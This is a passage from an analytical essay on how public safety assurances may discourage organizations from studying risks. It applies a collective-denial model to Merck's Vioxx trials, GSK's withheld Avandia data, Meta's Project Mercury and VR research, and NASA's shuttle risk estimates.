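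For example, suppose that two managers share a project and the chance of good news is 0.9. If both carry on, each gains 10 if the news was good and loses 10 if it was bad. If only one carries on after bad news, each loses 5. Carrying on costs a manager 1, and anticipation adds half of whatever gain or loss the manager expects. The numbers are invented, but they satisfy the condition, because 0.1 × 20 = 2 is less than 0.5 × 10 = 5. After bad news, the first manager's payoffs are:

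| First manager | Second manager faces the news | Second manager denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Faces the news | 0 | −7.5 |
| Denies it | −1 | −7 |

If the second manager faces the news, the first is better off facing it too. If she denied it, she would lose 1 by carrying on and 5 in losses, and gain only 5 from false hope. If the second manager denies the news, the first loses 7.5 by facing it (5 in losses and 2.5 in dread) and 7 by denying it (1 for carrying on and 10 in losses, minus 4 from hope), so denial is slightly better for her. Hope is worth less here because a habitual denier knows that her good news may be false, so she expects 8 instead of 10. Both managers would be much better off if they faced the news together, but neither gains by facing it alone.

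Bénabou's model contains no public assurances. An assurance would probably increase the loss from carrying on after bad news, since customers and courts might later hold the firm to what it said. That could either strengthen denial or end it. If the loss when both carry on rises from 10 to 15, and the loss when one does rises from 5 to 7.5, a manager whose partner is in denial gets −11.25 by facing the news and −12.25 by denying it, so she now prefers to face it. Bénabou shows that a worse outcome can also push a realistic group into denial, if members' outcomes depend enough on one another. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether a larger loss from contradicting an assurance makes people in a firm more or less honest with themselves.

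Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of thinking at the level of a firm or market. His supporting cases, such as NASA and Enron, are a biased sample because they come largely from inquiries and histories of failure.

### From spokespeople to engineers

In the experiments, the person who made the argument was also the person whose belief changed. In a company, a press officer may give the assurance while an engineer estimates the risk. Bénabou's model suggests one way the belief could spread. When some members of the organization affect others more than they are affected in return, denial passes mainly from managers to workers, because workers may lose their jobs if managers are too optimistic, whereas managers lose little if workers are. An assurance from a chief executive should therefore influence engineers more than the same assurance from a press officer,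 who has no power over their jobs.

Engineers may also persuade themselves when they help prepare safety assurances. Supplying the press officer with technical points or preparing the chief executive for a hearing involves the same one-sided search for arguments as preparing for a debate. At TEPCO, employees themselves told visitors that the plants were safe. Unlike debaters, however, engineers also see failed tests, which may keep their beliefs closer to the facts.

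Belief in an assurance can affect safety work even if the engineers don't share it. An executive who controls the budget and believes the assurance may not fund a study, however worried the engineers are. NASA's managers, for example, had far more faith in the shuttle than its working engineers did.

A firm can also end up with staff who believe its product is safe without anyone changing their mind, because people who doubt the product may refuse to work on it or may leave. Random assignment ruled this out in the debating study, but firms do not assign their staff at random. If a survey showed that a company's safety staff trust its product more than outside experts do, that would therefore be weak evidence that the staff had persuaded themselves.

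### Telling belief from calculation

Records of what people did with their own money are some of the best evidence of what they believed. Bénabou cites a study finding that managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers, or financial analysts who covered other industries. Schwardmann and colleagues cite evidence that financial advisers put their own savings into the poorly performing funds they earned commissions for selling. Someone who knew that a product was bad would be unlikely to buy it. An investigator studying a firm's safety claims could check whether its executives used the product at home, or sold their shares soon after a worrying result. Share sales are weaker evidence, because executives also sell to pay taxes or buy houses.

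Private messages help show what their writers believed if the writers did not expect outsiders to read them. Edward Scolnick's email at Merck, saying that the company could not be certain about Vioxx without a study, is evidence that he had not talked himself into certainty. Confident emails are harder to interpret, because a manager with doubts could also write them, knowing that a court may read them.

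Dated risk estimates would provide the evidence closest to that of the debating study. If an engineer's estimate fell after she began preparing the company's public defence, and no new data had arrived, self-persuasion would be a plausible explanation. It would be more convincing if colleagues who had the same data but no part in the defence had not changed their estimates. An engineer might also lower the official figure without believing it, so an investigator would want to see her private notes too.

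The reasons people gave for rejecting a study can also help show whether they believed in the product or were calculating. A manager who believes in it will tend to write that the study is unnecessary, while one who is calculating may worry about having to disclose the result. An offer from a university to run the study for free would distinguish them better, because a believer who trusted the university's methods would have little reason to refuse. Even a refusal would not prove calculation, because participants in the experiment by Soldà and colleagues also favoured information likely to flatter them, although they had no lawsuit to fear.

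## Studies not run, stopped or left unpublished in drug and social media companies

Patients who sued Merck over Vioxx obtained its internal emails and slides, which provide an unusually full record of a company deciding whether to study a risk. The documents show Merck's scientists and marketers discussing what a trial might reveal about the drug's effect on the heart, and why they might not want to run one.

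### What Merck feared a trial would show

Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocks only COX-2, so Merck hoped to sell it as a painkiller that was less likely to harm the stomach. But COX-1 also helps blood to clot, which is why people at risk of a heart attack often take low doses of aspirin to block it. Patients who switched from an older painkiller to Vioxx might therefore lose some protection against heart attacks.

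*How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes 1996 emails in which Merck staff discussed a "substantial chance" that patients on Vioxx would have significantly more heart attacks than others in a trial. In February 1997, Merck executive Briggs Morrison warned that if a trial barred patients from taking aspirin, those on Vioxx would get more blood clots, which would "kill" the drug. But allowing aspirin would weaken the evidence that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, according to a 1996 memo that California Healthline describes. Merck researcher Alise Reicin suggested leaving out patients who already had heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

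Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, gave a more innocent explanation at a 2004 hearing, published as the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). He testified that in 1996 nobody had a theory that drugs like Vioxx could harm the heart, and that his staff expected the older painkillers to protect it. Morrison's email supports Gilmartin's account, because Morrison attributed the extra clots to Vioxx not blocking COX-1. But even if Gilmartin was right, a patient would be more likely to have a heart attack on Vioxx than on an older painkiller, and leaving out the most vulnerable patients would make that difference harder to detect.

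Merck's staff wrote these emails before Vioxx went on sale in May 1999, so the company had not yet assured doctors that the drug was safe for the heart. The wish to sell the drug is enough to explain the emails.

### The VIGOR trial and the release of April 2000

The first solid evidence came from VIGOR, a trial Merck designed for a different purpose. The company wanted to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, and hoped to have the stomach warning removed from Vioxx's label. The trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen at a usual dose or Vioxx at twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. It excluded people who needed aspirin for their hearts.

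In March 2000 the researchers learned which patients had taken which drug. Those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but nearly five times as many heart attacks (0.4 per cent of patients against 0.1 per cent). Their risk on a broader count of cardiovascular events was 2.37 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.39 to 4.06), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

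The heart result was easy to miss when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial that November. Berman points out that the paper gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but gave the heart result as the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which was 0.2. The paper also left out a graph of heart attacks over time that Merck submitted to the FDA.

Scolnick, the head of research, wrote on 9 March that the heart problems were "clearly there" and that the drug's mechanism caused them, as Merck had feared. Merck had little evidence for its rival explanation, that naproxen protects the heart. Reicin sent Scolnick the only relevant study she could find, which concerned a different painkiller. Green, in *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and Pharmaceutical Ethics*, quotes a Merck press release of 27 March acknowledging that no earlier trial of naproxen had shown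 such an effect.

Merck then found reassuring data in a trial it was already running, which compared Vioxx with a placebo in more than 2,000 people to see whether the drug slowed Alzheimer's disease. Early results showed no difference in heart problems. On 25 April Scolnick cited these results to Merck's board in support of the naproxen explanation. Three days later the company issued its news release affirming the drug's cardiovascular safety.

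In the same month, however, Scolnick told a colleague that he was in "minor agony" over the drug, as Insurance Journal reported. He proposed the trial against Tylenol in the same email. In January 2001 he wrote to Gilmartin, in capitals, that nobody could know for certain that naproxen explained the whole difference. By then he may have thought naproxen was the most likely explanation, but he knew that Merck had not proved it.

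### "The implied message is not favorable"

In May 2000, Merck's senior research and marketing executives considered a trial to find out whether Vioxx harmed the heart, and decided against it. According to a slide prepared for the meeting, the study's "implied message is not favorable". Alex Berenson and three colleagues reported on the slide in a New York Times investigation published on 14 November 2004. According to the slide, there was also no "compelling marketing need" for the study, and the data would arrive too late for the critical period, when Vioxx was competing with Pfizer's Celebrex.

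Berman also quotes a fear that the study would send the "wrong signal about the company's confidence in Vioxx". This phrase is the reporters' description of what the marketers apparently thought, so it is weaker evidence than the slide. The reporters also found that Merck's scientists doubted that such a trial was feasible, since it might need up to 50,000 patients.

The slide is the best evidence in the case that a public assurance affected research. It dates from within weeks of the April release, and the "implied message" objection is about what outsiders would conclude from the mere existence of a study. In the worked example of a firm deciding whether to test, the cost of contradiction arose only if the result was bad. An unfavourable implied message is a much stronger deterrent because it harms the firm even if the result is good, since doctors learn that the manufacturer has doubts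 as soon as the study starts. In the example, when every other firm that could test was doing so, it took a cost of about 52 on bad results to stop a firm from testing, but a cost of just over 10 on the test itself would have been enough.

This doesn't prove that the release changed the decision. A firm that had never said anything publicly about heart safety might also worry that a heart trial would alarm doctors, and the slide's points about marketing need and timing are unrelated to any assurance.

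Merck did pay for large trials when it had something to gain. It hoped to use VIGOR to remove the stomach warning from Vioxx's label. Merck's marketing division ran another trial, ADVANTAGE, to get doctors used to prescribing the drug, and the editors of the journal that published it later called such trials "marketing in the guise of science". Merck had less to gain from a heart trial, because doctors who believed its April press release already assumed the best result such a trial could produce.

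Merck's sales staff gave doctors an even stronger assurance. The Los Angeles Times' *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal* describes a pamphlet the staff received in April 2000 to calm doctors worried by VIGOR. According to Green, one panel presented patients on Vioxx as eight times less likely to die from heart attacks and strokes than patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs. The figure came from short studies done before approval, which Merck's executives knew had limited scientific value.

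In August 2001 three cardiologists, Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol, wrote in a medical journal that a trial of Vioxx's heart risk was "mandatory". Merck instead published a pooled analysis of its existing trials, which found no excess of heart problems on the drug. Five of the seven authors worked for Merck. Morrison had complained that August about the company's use of pooled data, which he thought showed "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data".

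### When the risk was detectable

In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 randomised trials that Merck had completed by the time it withdrew Vioxx. They obtained the data through litigation, MDedge reported. They calculated what an analyst with all the placebo comparisons would have seen on successive dates. The table shows the risk of death or of a serious event caused by a blood clot, such as a heart attack, relative to placebo, where 1 means no difference.

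| Data available by | Risk on Vioxx relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The estimate for December 2000 is alarming but very imprecise, and the one for June 2001 is of borderline statistical significance. By April 2002 the evidence was fairly strong, and Merck kept selling Vioxx for almost two and a half more years. Because these trials compared Vioxx with a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen cannot explain the difference.

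Merck said that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions", and all its authors had worked as consultants for people suing the company. Repeated checks of accumulating data will also sometimes show a pattern that is due to chance. But an earlier analysis by Peter Jüni and colleagues, covering 18 randomised trials and 11 observational studies, had reached a similar conclusion. It found that the risk was evident by 2000, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. Borderline results in 2001 would not have justified withdrawing the drug, but they were a good reason to run the trial that Merck had turned down.

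### Merck's defence

Gilmartin told the senators that he had believed wholeheartedly in Vioxx, and that his wife took it until the day Merck withdrew it. This is good evidence that he was sincere. Merck's board commissioned a review from a former judge, John Martin. According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006), Martin likewise found that the company's scientists had never set out to conceal the risk, though they had misjudged the cause of the heart problems.

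William Bowen, who led the board committee that oversaw the review, told the Los Angeles Times that the board mainly wanted to know whether senior people had knowingly put patients at risk. Green argues that a drug company should be judged more strictly, by whether it relied on sound data. He accepts that Merck's managers may have believed the naproxen explanation, but thinks they did not meet that standard.

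Merck's work on a new version of Vioxx is harder to interpret. Berman reports that after VIGOR, Scolnick discussed patenting a version with an added drug to prevent clots, which looks like an admission that Vioxx caused them. According to CBS News, Scolnick testified in 2005 that Merck did the work because it knew the label would have to carry some heart warning. The plan is also consistent with the naproxen explanation, since the added drug would have given Vioxx the protection it lacked.

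Merck also argued that it would have been unethical to give people with arthritis a placebo and leave them in pain for a long time. This rules out one design for a heart trial, but Merck could still have compared Vioxx with a painkiller other than naproxen, or with a placebo in people who weren't in pain.

Merck was already running a trial of the second kind. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) describes APPROVe, in which 2,587 people with a history of growths in the large bowel took Vioxx or a placebo. Merck hoped to show that three years of treatment would stop the growths from returning. In September 2004 an outside board monitoring the trial warned the company about heart problems. By then 45 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack or similar event, compared with 25 of 1,299 on placebo, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx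 From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck announced Vioxx's withdrawal within a week.

The strongest part of Merck's defence is Gilmartin's statement that the company found the risk only because it kept studying the drug for so long, and that a trial shorter than 18 months would have shown no difference. Merck withdrew Vioxx quickly once it had the result, although Gilmartin believed the company could have kept it on sale with a new label.

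The FDA also claimed some of the credit, with its official Sandra Kweder telling the senators that the finding resulted from the agency's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". She said that Merck began these trials to explore new uses for Vioxx and that the FDA insisted on careful monitoring of the heart. APPROVe also avoided the problem Merck's executives discussed in May 2000, since a trial about bowel growths did not imply that the manufacturer was worried about heart attacks. Merck was willing to collect the data as part of a study with a commercial purpose, and the finding came more than four years after VIGOR.

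The lawsuits did not resolve whether Merck had avoided studying the risk. A Texas jury awarded $253 million in the first trial, but *Merck wins big in Vioxx lawsuits* (Parloff, 2008) reported that appeal courts had overturned one verdict and part of another. By then, Merck had agreed to settle thousands of claims for $4.85 billion.

### Avandia and results kept inside the company

Merck published VIGOR, but GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) withheld some results from its studies of Avandia, a diabetes drug that went on sale in 1999. In 2007 Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and estimated that Avandia raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 per cent. They could find many of the trial results only because a lawsuit over an antidepressant had led GSK to post its trials online.

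The Senate Finance Committee then examined GSK's documents. A staff report released in February 2010 by the committee's leaders, Max Baucus and Charles Grassley, described the company's own pooled analyses, which had found about a 30 per cent increase in heart problems caused by poor blood supply. GSK had given the analyses to the FDA in 2006. But in 2007 it publicly disputed Nissen's conclusion, while its head of research told colleagues by email that GSK, Nissen and the FDA had reached comparable estimates.

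In July 2010 the committee released emails from 2001 in which a GSK executive ruled out publishing two unfavourable trials and hoped they would not "see the light of day". In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to several charges, including failing to report some safety data on Avandia to the FDA. The plea shows that the company withheld data from its regulator, but not that it did so to protect its public statements.

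In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on Avandia after outside experts re-examined a large GSK trial and found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs. GSK may therefore have hidden signs of a danger that was small or nonexistent. But its executives could not have known this in 2001, and a frightening result can damage sales whether or not later trials confirm it.

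In economic models of disclosure, a firm tests more when it is allowed to keep bad results to itself, which is consistent with GSK having run the trials. Laws that make firms register trials and publish results remove this option and may therefore reduce testing, so they work best alongside laws that require the studies.

### Project Mercury and virtual reality at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can release a product in the United States without a regulator's approval, and can usually choose whether to study how its products affect users' mental health. In March 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a congressional committee that, according to the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could have mental health benefits.

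In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, which asked people to stop using Facebook and measured how they felt. In internal documents quoted in the filing, Meta recorded that people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

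The plaintiffs say Meta called off further work because it disliked the result, which it blamed on hostile media coverage of the company. They quote a researcher who assured Meta's policy chief, Nick Clegg, that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and an employee who compared keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's conduct. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, and that this shows little about the effect of using it.

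Stone's objection is serious. Unlike participants in a drug trial, who can take a placebo without knowing it, people who stop using Facebook always know that they have stopped, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. However, every experiment of this kind has this weakness, and Meta could have foreseen it when it designed the study. Meta's explanation would be more convincing if the company had then tried a better design. The plaintiffs' account would be weaker if documents showed that Meta's researchers had raised the flaw before they saw the result. The documents were not public when Reuters reported on the filing, so readers had only the quotations that one side's lawyers had chosen.

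Meta did let outside researchers study nearly the same question. Before the 2020 US election, it cooperated with Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues on an experiment with about 35,000 users, mainly to study politics. In a paper published in 2025, they reported that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04. Both effects are small, and the experiment had the same problem with expectations as Project Mercury. Meta's cooperation suggests that it did not refuse outright to study the subject, though a company might reasonably expect less embarrassment from a study about elections than from one about harm.

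In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children who used the company's virtual reality headsets. The employees said that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes blocked this research. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, said that his manager made him delete a recording in which a teenager described adults propositioning his younger brother. Meta replied that the employees had used a few examples to construct a false story, and that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That requirement could explain the deletion of the recording, but not why lawyers blocked a study in advance, if they did.

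Two court decisions since then have gone against Meta over harm to young people, but neither establishes why it ended Project Mercury. In March 2026 a jury reached a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google for harming a teenager's mental health, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Ordered To Pay $567 Million In Landmark New Mexico Court Ruling* reported that in August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million over harm to young users, most of which would go to mental health treatment.

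A third decision dealt more directly with what a company says about its own investigations. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a personality quiz harvested data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles, and a political consulting firm used the data to target advertisements. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reported that jurors found over 43 million violations of state consumer law. They also found that Facebook's process assurances about its later investigations into other app developers had misled the public. But they found that the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

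### Whether the 2021 leak taught firms to study less

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and Congress a large set of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls' feelings about their bodies. In a public post that October, Zuckerberg warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects sends the message that it is "safer not to look at all", and said that other companies seemed to have already concluded this. He was defending himself, but the argument is sound as far as it goes. If a leak doubles a manager's estimate of the chance that a damaging result will get out, it also doubles the expected harm to the company from such a result.

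The employees who came forward in 2025 gave the most direct evidence of this. They said that about six weeks after Haugen's leak, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children and harassment. Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would protect their work from disclosure in court, and advised them to write more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal" or "not compliant". If they are right about the timing, the leak is a plausible cause, though Meta was also facing new lawsuits and investigations.

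Meta responded that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety and wellbeing of young people, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. This counts against the idea that Meta stopped studying these issues. But without the number of studies it approved before the leak, or turned down afterwards, it is unclear from this figure whether research rose or fell. The figure would also count a study of whether teenagers like a safety feature the same as one that measures how often adults approach them. Meta also laid off about 11,000 employees in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts in March 2023, so even a clear fall in research might have been unrelated to Haugen's leak.

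There is little evidence about other companies beyond Zuckerberg's remark. A useful comparison would count how many safety studies employees proposed, and how many managers approved, at several social media companies before and after October 2021. It would also need to examine how researchers wrote up their results, because under the rules the employees described, a company could run as many studies as before while making the findings harder for a court, and perhaps for its own managers, to understand.

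## Risk estimates and safety staffing in the space shuttle programme

Merck and Meta had to decide whether to collect evidence, but when NASA estimated the risk of its space shuttle, much of the evidence already existed in the records of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. NASA's managers still had to decide what those records implied about the shuttle and how many people to employ to watch for new problems.

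NASA is a government agency with no shareholders to sue it, but in the early 1980s it also sold launches, in competition with Europe's Ariane rocket. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA charged commercial customers $42 million a launch, less than a third of the actual cost. A 1983 brochure called the shuttle "the most reliable, flexible, and cost-effective launch system in the world". By the end of 1985 the shuttle had launched 24 communications satellites, and customers had ordered 44 more commercial launches. A finding that the shuttle was dangerous could therefore have reduced NASA's sales, as it would a firm's, and also its public funding.

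### The Apollo estimate

NASA may have stopped calculating the risk of accidents long before the shuttle flew, because it feared the numbers would alarm the public. Jones, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, reaches this conclusion in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021), and traces the decision to the Apollo moon programme of the 1960s. NASA analysts had used probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of component failures and outside events into the probability of an accident. They put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm", and ended the work.

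Jones took both quotations from a 1989 magazine article by Bell and Esch, and in the quoted remark the administrator does not say what the numbers would harm. Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues (2002) are more cautious about this account in NASA's own manual, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners*. They introduce the story with "Legend has it" and refer to a calculation "of some sort". They say the result was so disappointing that NASA lost interest in such calculations until 1986, and they don't mention the public. NASA (2018) told the story as fact in a presentation, but the only reason it gave was that the estimated risk "was believed to be too high".

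There is also a technical explanation. According to *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001), the Apollo analysts used cautiously high failure rates for each subsystem, which made the overall result far too pessimistic. As an invented example, suppose that a spacecraft works only if all of its 1,000 parts work, and that each part fails once in 1,000 missions. The chance of success is 37 per cent. If an analyst triples every failure rate to be cautious, the estimate drops to 5 per cent.

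Apollo's record supports this explanation. Six of its seven attempts to land on the moon succeeded, and all seven crews came home. If the chance of success had been 5 per cent per mission, the odds against at least six successes would have been about ten million to one. Jones would answer that knowing the danger made Apollo's engineers exceptionally careful, so the missions that flew were safer than the ones the analysts had assessed.

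Both explanations can be true, since an administrator who distrusts an alarming number has more reason to keep it from the public. But the only evidence for the public-relations motive is one second-hand remark, so Apollo is not a clear case of an organisation ending an investigation to protect its image.

For the shuttle, NASA mostly listed the ways each part could fail and how serious each failure would be. Such a list shows which parts could destroy the vehicle, but not how likely they are to do so. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the shuttle had 2,369 items on its critical list before the Challenger accident in 1986, and 4,686 after NASA reviewed the list. Without probabilities, managers had little basis for deciding which items to fix first.

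### Estimates for the boosters and engines

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the shuttle, and the failure of one destroyed Challenger. Feynman's appendix to the accident report describes how Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, estimated the risk from the history of solid-fuel rockets. Ullian counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Some of these flights were early ones for new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

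NASA officials objected that the rockets in Ullian's count were uncrewed. They wrote in 1985 that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

The officials were writing for a safety analysis of missions that would carry plutonium, such as the Galileo probe to Jupiter. An accident could scatter the plutonium, so NASA had to estimate the risk of a launch after all. Jones describes a first study in which analysts found that solid boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set that record aside and relied on its own judgement that a booster would fail once in 1,000 launches, or perhaps once in 10,000. The Air Force complained of "the disregarding of that data" and of risk levels assigned "apparently per sponsor direction". Johnson Space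 Center, which managed the shuttle programme, used 1 in 100,000 in its own analysis.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon give a similar account. NASA required the analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, and those experts put the risk of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. The early studies therefore concluded that NASA would lose a shuttle only once in several thousand flights.

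NASA replaced an estimate based on experience with a much lower one in a study that outsiders would use to judge whether a launch was safe. This is much better evidence than the Apollo story for the claim that an outside audience can affect an estimate. It still does not prove that anyone chose the number to protect an earlier public claim, because NASA also needed a low figure to get its probe launched. The Air Force also seems to have been inferring who gave the instruction, since it used the word "apparently".

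Feynman collected four estimates for the shuttle's main engines, and these varied even more. The last column of the table shows what each would imply for the 135 flights the shuttle eventually made, if the risk had never changed.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of engine failure per flight | Chance of at least one failure in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
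| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% |
| NASA engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 | 36% |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 to 2 in 100 | 74 to 93% |

Feynman also made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for a total of about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of these failures came in the first half of that time, so the engines were improving. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this amounts to one surprise in 500 uses of an engine. He concluded that the risk to a mission was unlikely to be below 1 in 500, before adding the risk from faults that engineers knew about but had not yet fixed.

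Neither of the shuttle's two fatal accidents began in a main engine, so the independent engineer may have been too pessimistic, though NASA also fitted newer engines later. Management's figure is harder to defend. Even if Feynman's optimistic calculation overstated the risk by a factor of six, management's figure would still be 30 times too low.

The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was much closer to that of NASA's management than to that of Marshall's engineers, although Feynman summed up the disagreement as one between working engineers and managers. Because Rocketdyne made the engine, its engineers' estimate fits the idea that people who have to vouch for a product come to rate it more highly. However, Marshall was also responsible for the engine, and four estimates are too few to separate the effect of a person's rank from that of their employer.

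### How little 24 safe flights could show

The shuttle flew safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99 to the power of 24, or 79 per cent. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100 per cent. The run of successes was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', so it should hardly have changed anyone's view of the risk.

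A single accident is far more informative, because one loss in 25 flights is nearly 800 times as likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights is about 39 per cent at a risk of 1 in 100, and about one in a million at 1 in 100,000.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis showing that near misses before the Challenger accident could have indicated a much higher risk than NASA assumed. Partial failures, such as damaged seals, happen more often than disasters, so they provide enough data for a usable estimate sooner.

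The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. A NASA study made near the end of the programme, reported by collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. At those rates, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 7 per cent. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. If these figures are right, the engineers' estimate was about ten times too low and the managers' about ten thousand times too low. The lack of a full analysis is enough to explain the engineers' error.

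### Whether managers believed their own figure

Feynman suggested two reasons for management's estimate. NASA may have wanted to convince the government that the agency was perfect, to keep its funding. Or the managers may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they had almost no communication with their own engineers.

NASA oversold the shuttle in other ways, so an inflated reliability figure would fit a pattern. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that in 1972 the agency's leaders promised the White House that the shuttle would cost $7.7 million per flight, and they justified the investment by projecting 50 flights a year. Many people in the White House budget office knew that the supporting studies were too optimistic. In 1985, its busiest year, the shuttle flew nine times, at more than $140 million a flight.

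But NASA also acted as if the shuttle were safe. It accepted a design with no escape system for the crew because it believed the shuttle would be far safer than any earlier spacecraft. It later flew a senator, a congressman and a schoolteacher. If managers had privately accepted a risk of 1 in 100, they would have been knowingly risking the lives of politicians who voted on their budget.

Officials also reasoned optimistically among themselves. On one flight, hot gas burned a rubber O-ring in a booster joint to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to burn at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. NASA's formula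 for predicting the damage also fitted past data so loosely that the next ring could easily have burned twice as deeply as predicted.

Officials used these arguments to decide whether to fly, so the optimism was not only meant to persuade Congress. Managers could have come to believe a figure that began as a sales claim, as the debaters came to believe the side they had to argue. Feynman's appendix doesn't show whether that happened, because it gives the managers' estimates at only one point in time.

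Standards stayed high in some parts of the programme, and Feynman thought the checking of the shuttle's flight software was of the highest quality. After the programmers tested their work, a separate group tested it again as if it were a customer, and treated any error it found as very serious. This group also worked for NASA, and the agency's public claims covered its work too. But managers had recently proposed cutting the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. NASA had already applied similar reasoning to its safety offices.

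### The "operational" label

On 4 July 1982, as the shuttle Columbia returned from the programme's fourth flight, President Ronald Reagan announced that the shuttles would be "fully operational" from the next flight. He said they were ready to provide "economical and routine access to space". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives two reasons for declaring this so early, neither related to what the four flights had shown about safety. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would have to wait while the shuttle was still officially in development, and it was losing its monopoly on commercial launches to Ariane.

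The label mattered inside NASA because the agency had different rules for vehicles in development and vehicles in routine service. Much of the evidence comes from *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission.

Before 1983, the managers of each major part of the shuttle had to report all problems and trends in flight-critical hardware to the programme's central management at Johnson. In March 1983 NASA limited this requirement to problems with shared hardware or with the connections between parts. Central management then stopped hearing about most safety problems within a single part, such as a booster. Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance, had proposed the change, writing in a memo that the old requirements had not been productive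 for the operational phase of the programme.

Raines wrote the memo in May 1986, four months after the accident, so it has the weakness of hindsight, as does TEPCO's remark about the difficulty of explaining. But a shortage of staff or money would have been at least as good an excuse, so there is little reason to think he invented this one. Unlike general complaints about NASA's culture, the memo connects the label to a particular safety decision.

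The Rogers Commission found that none of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to central management. O-ring damage became much more frequent in those years. The first nine flights had produced one case in the main booster joints, but more than half of the next 16 had damage or leaks there. Nobody put the data together before the accident. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, said that once someone did, it "just jumps off the page at you".

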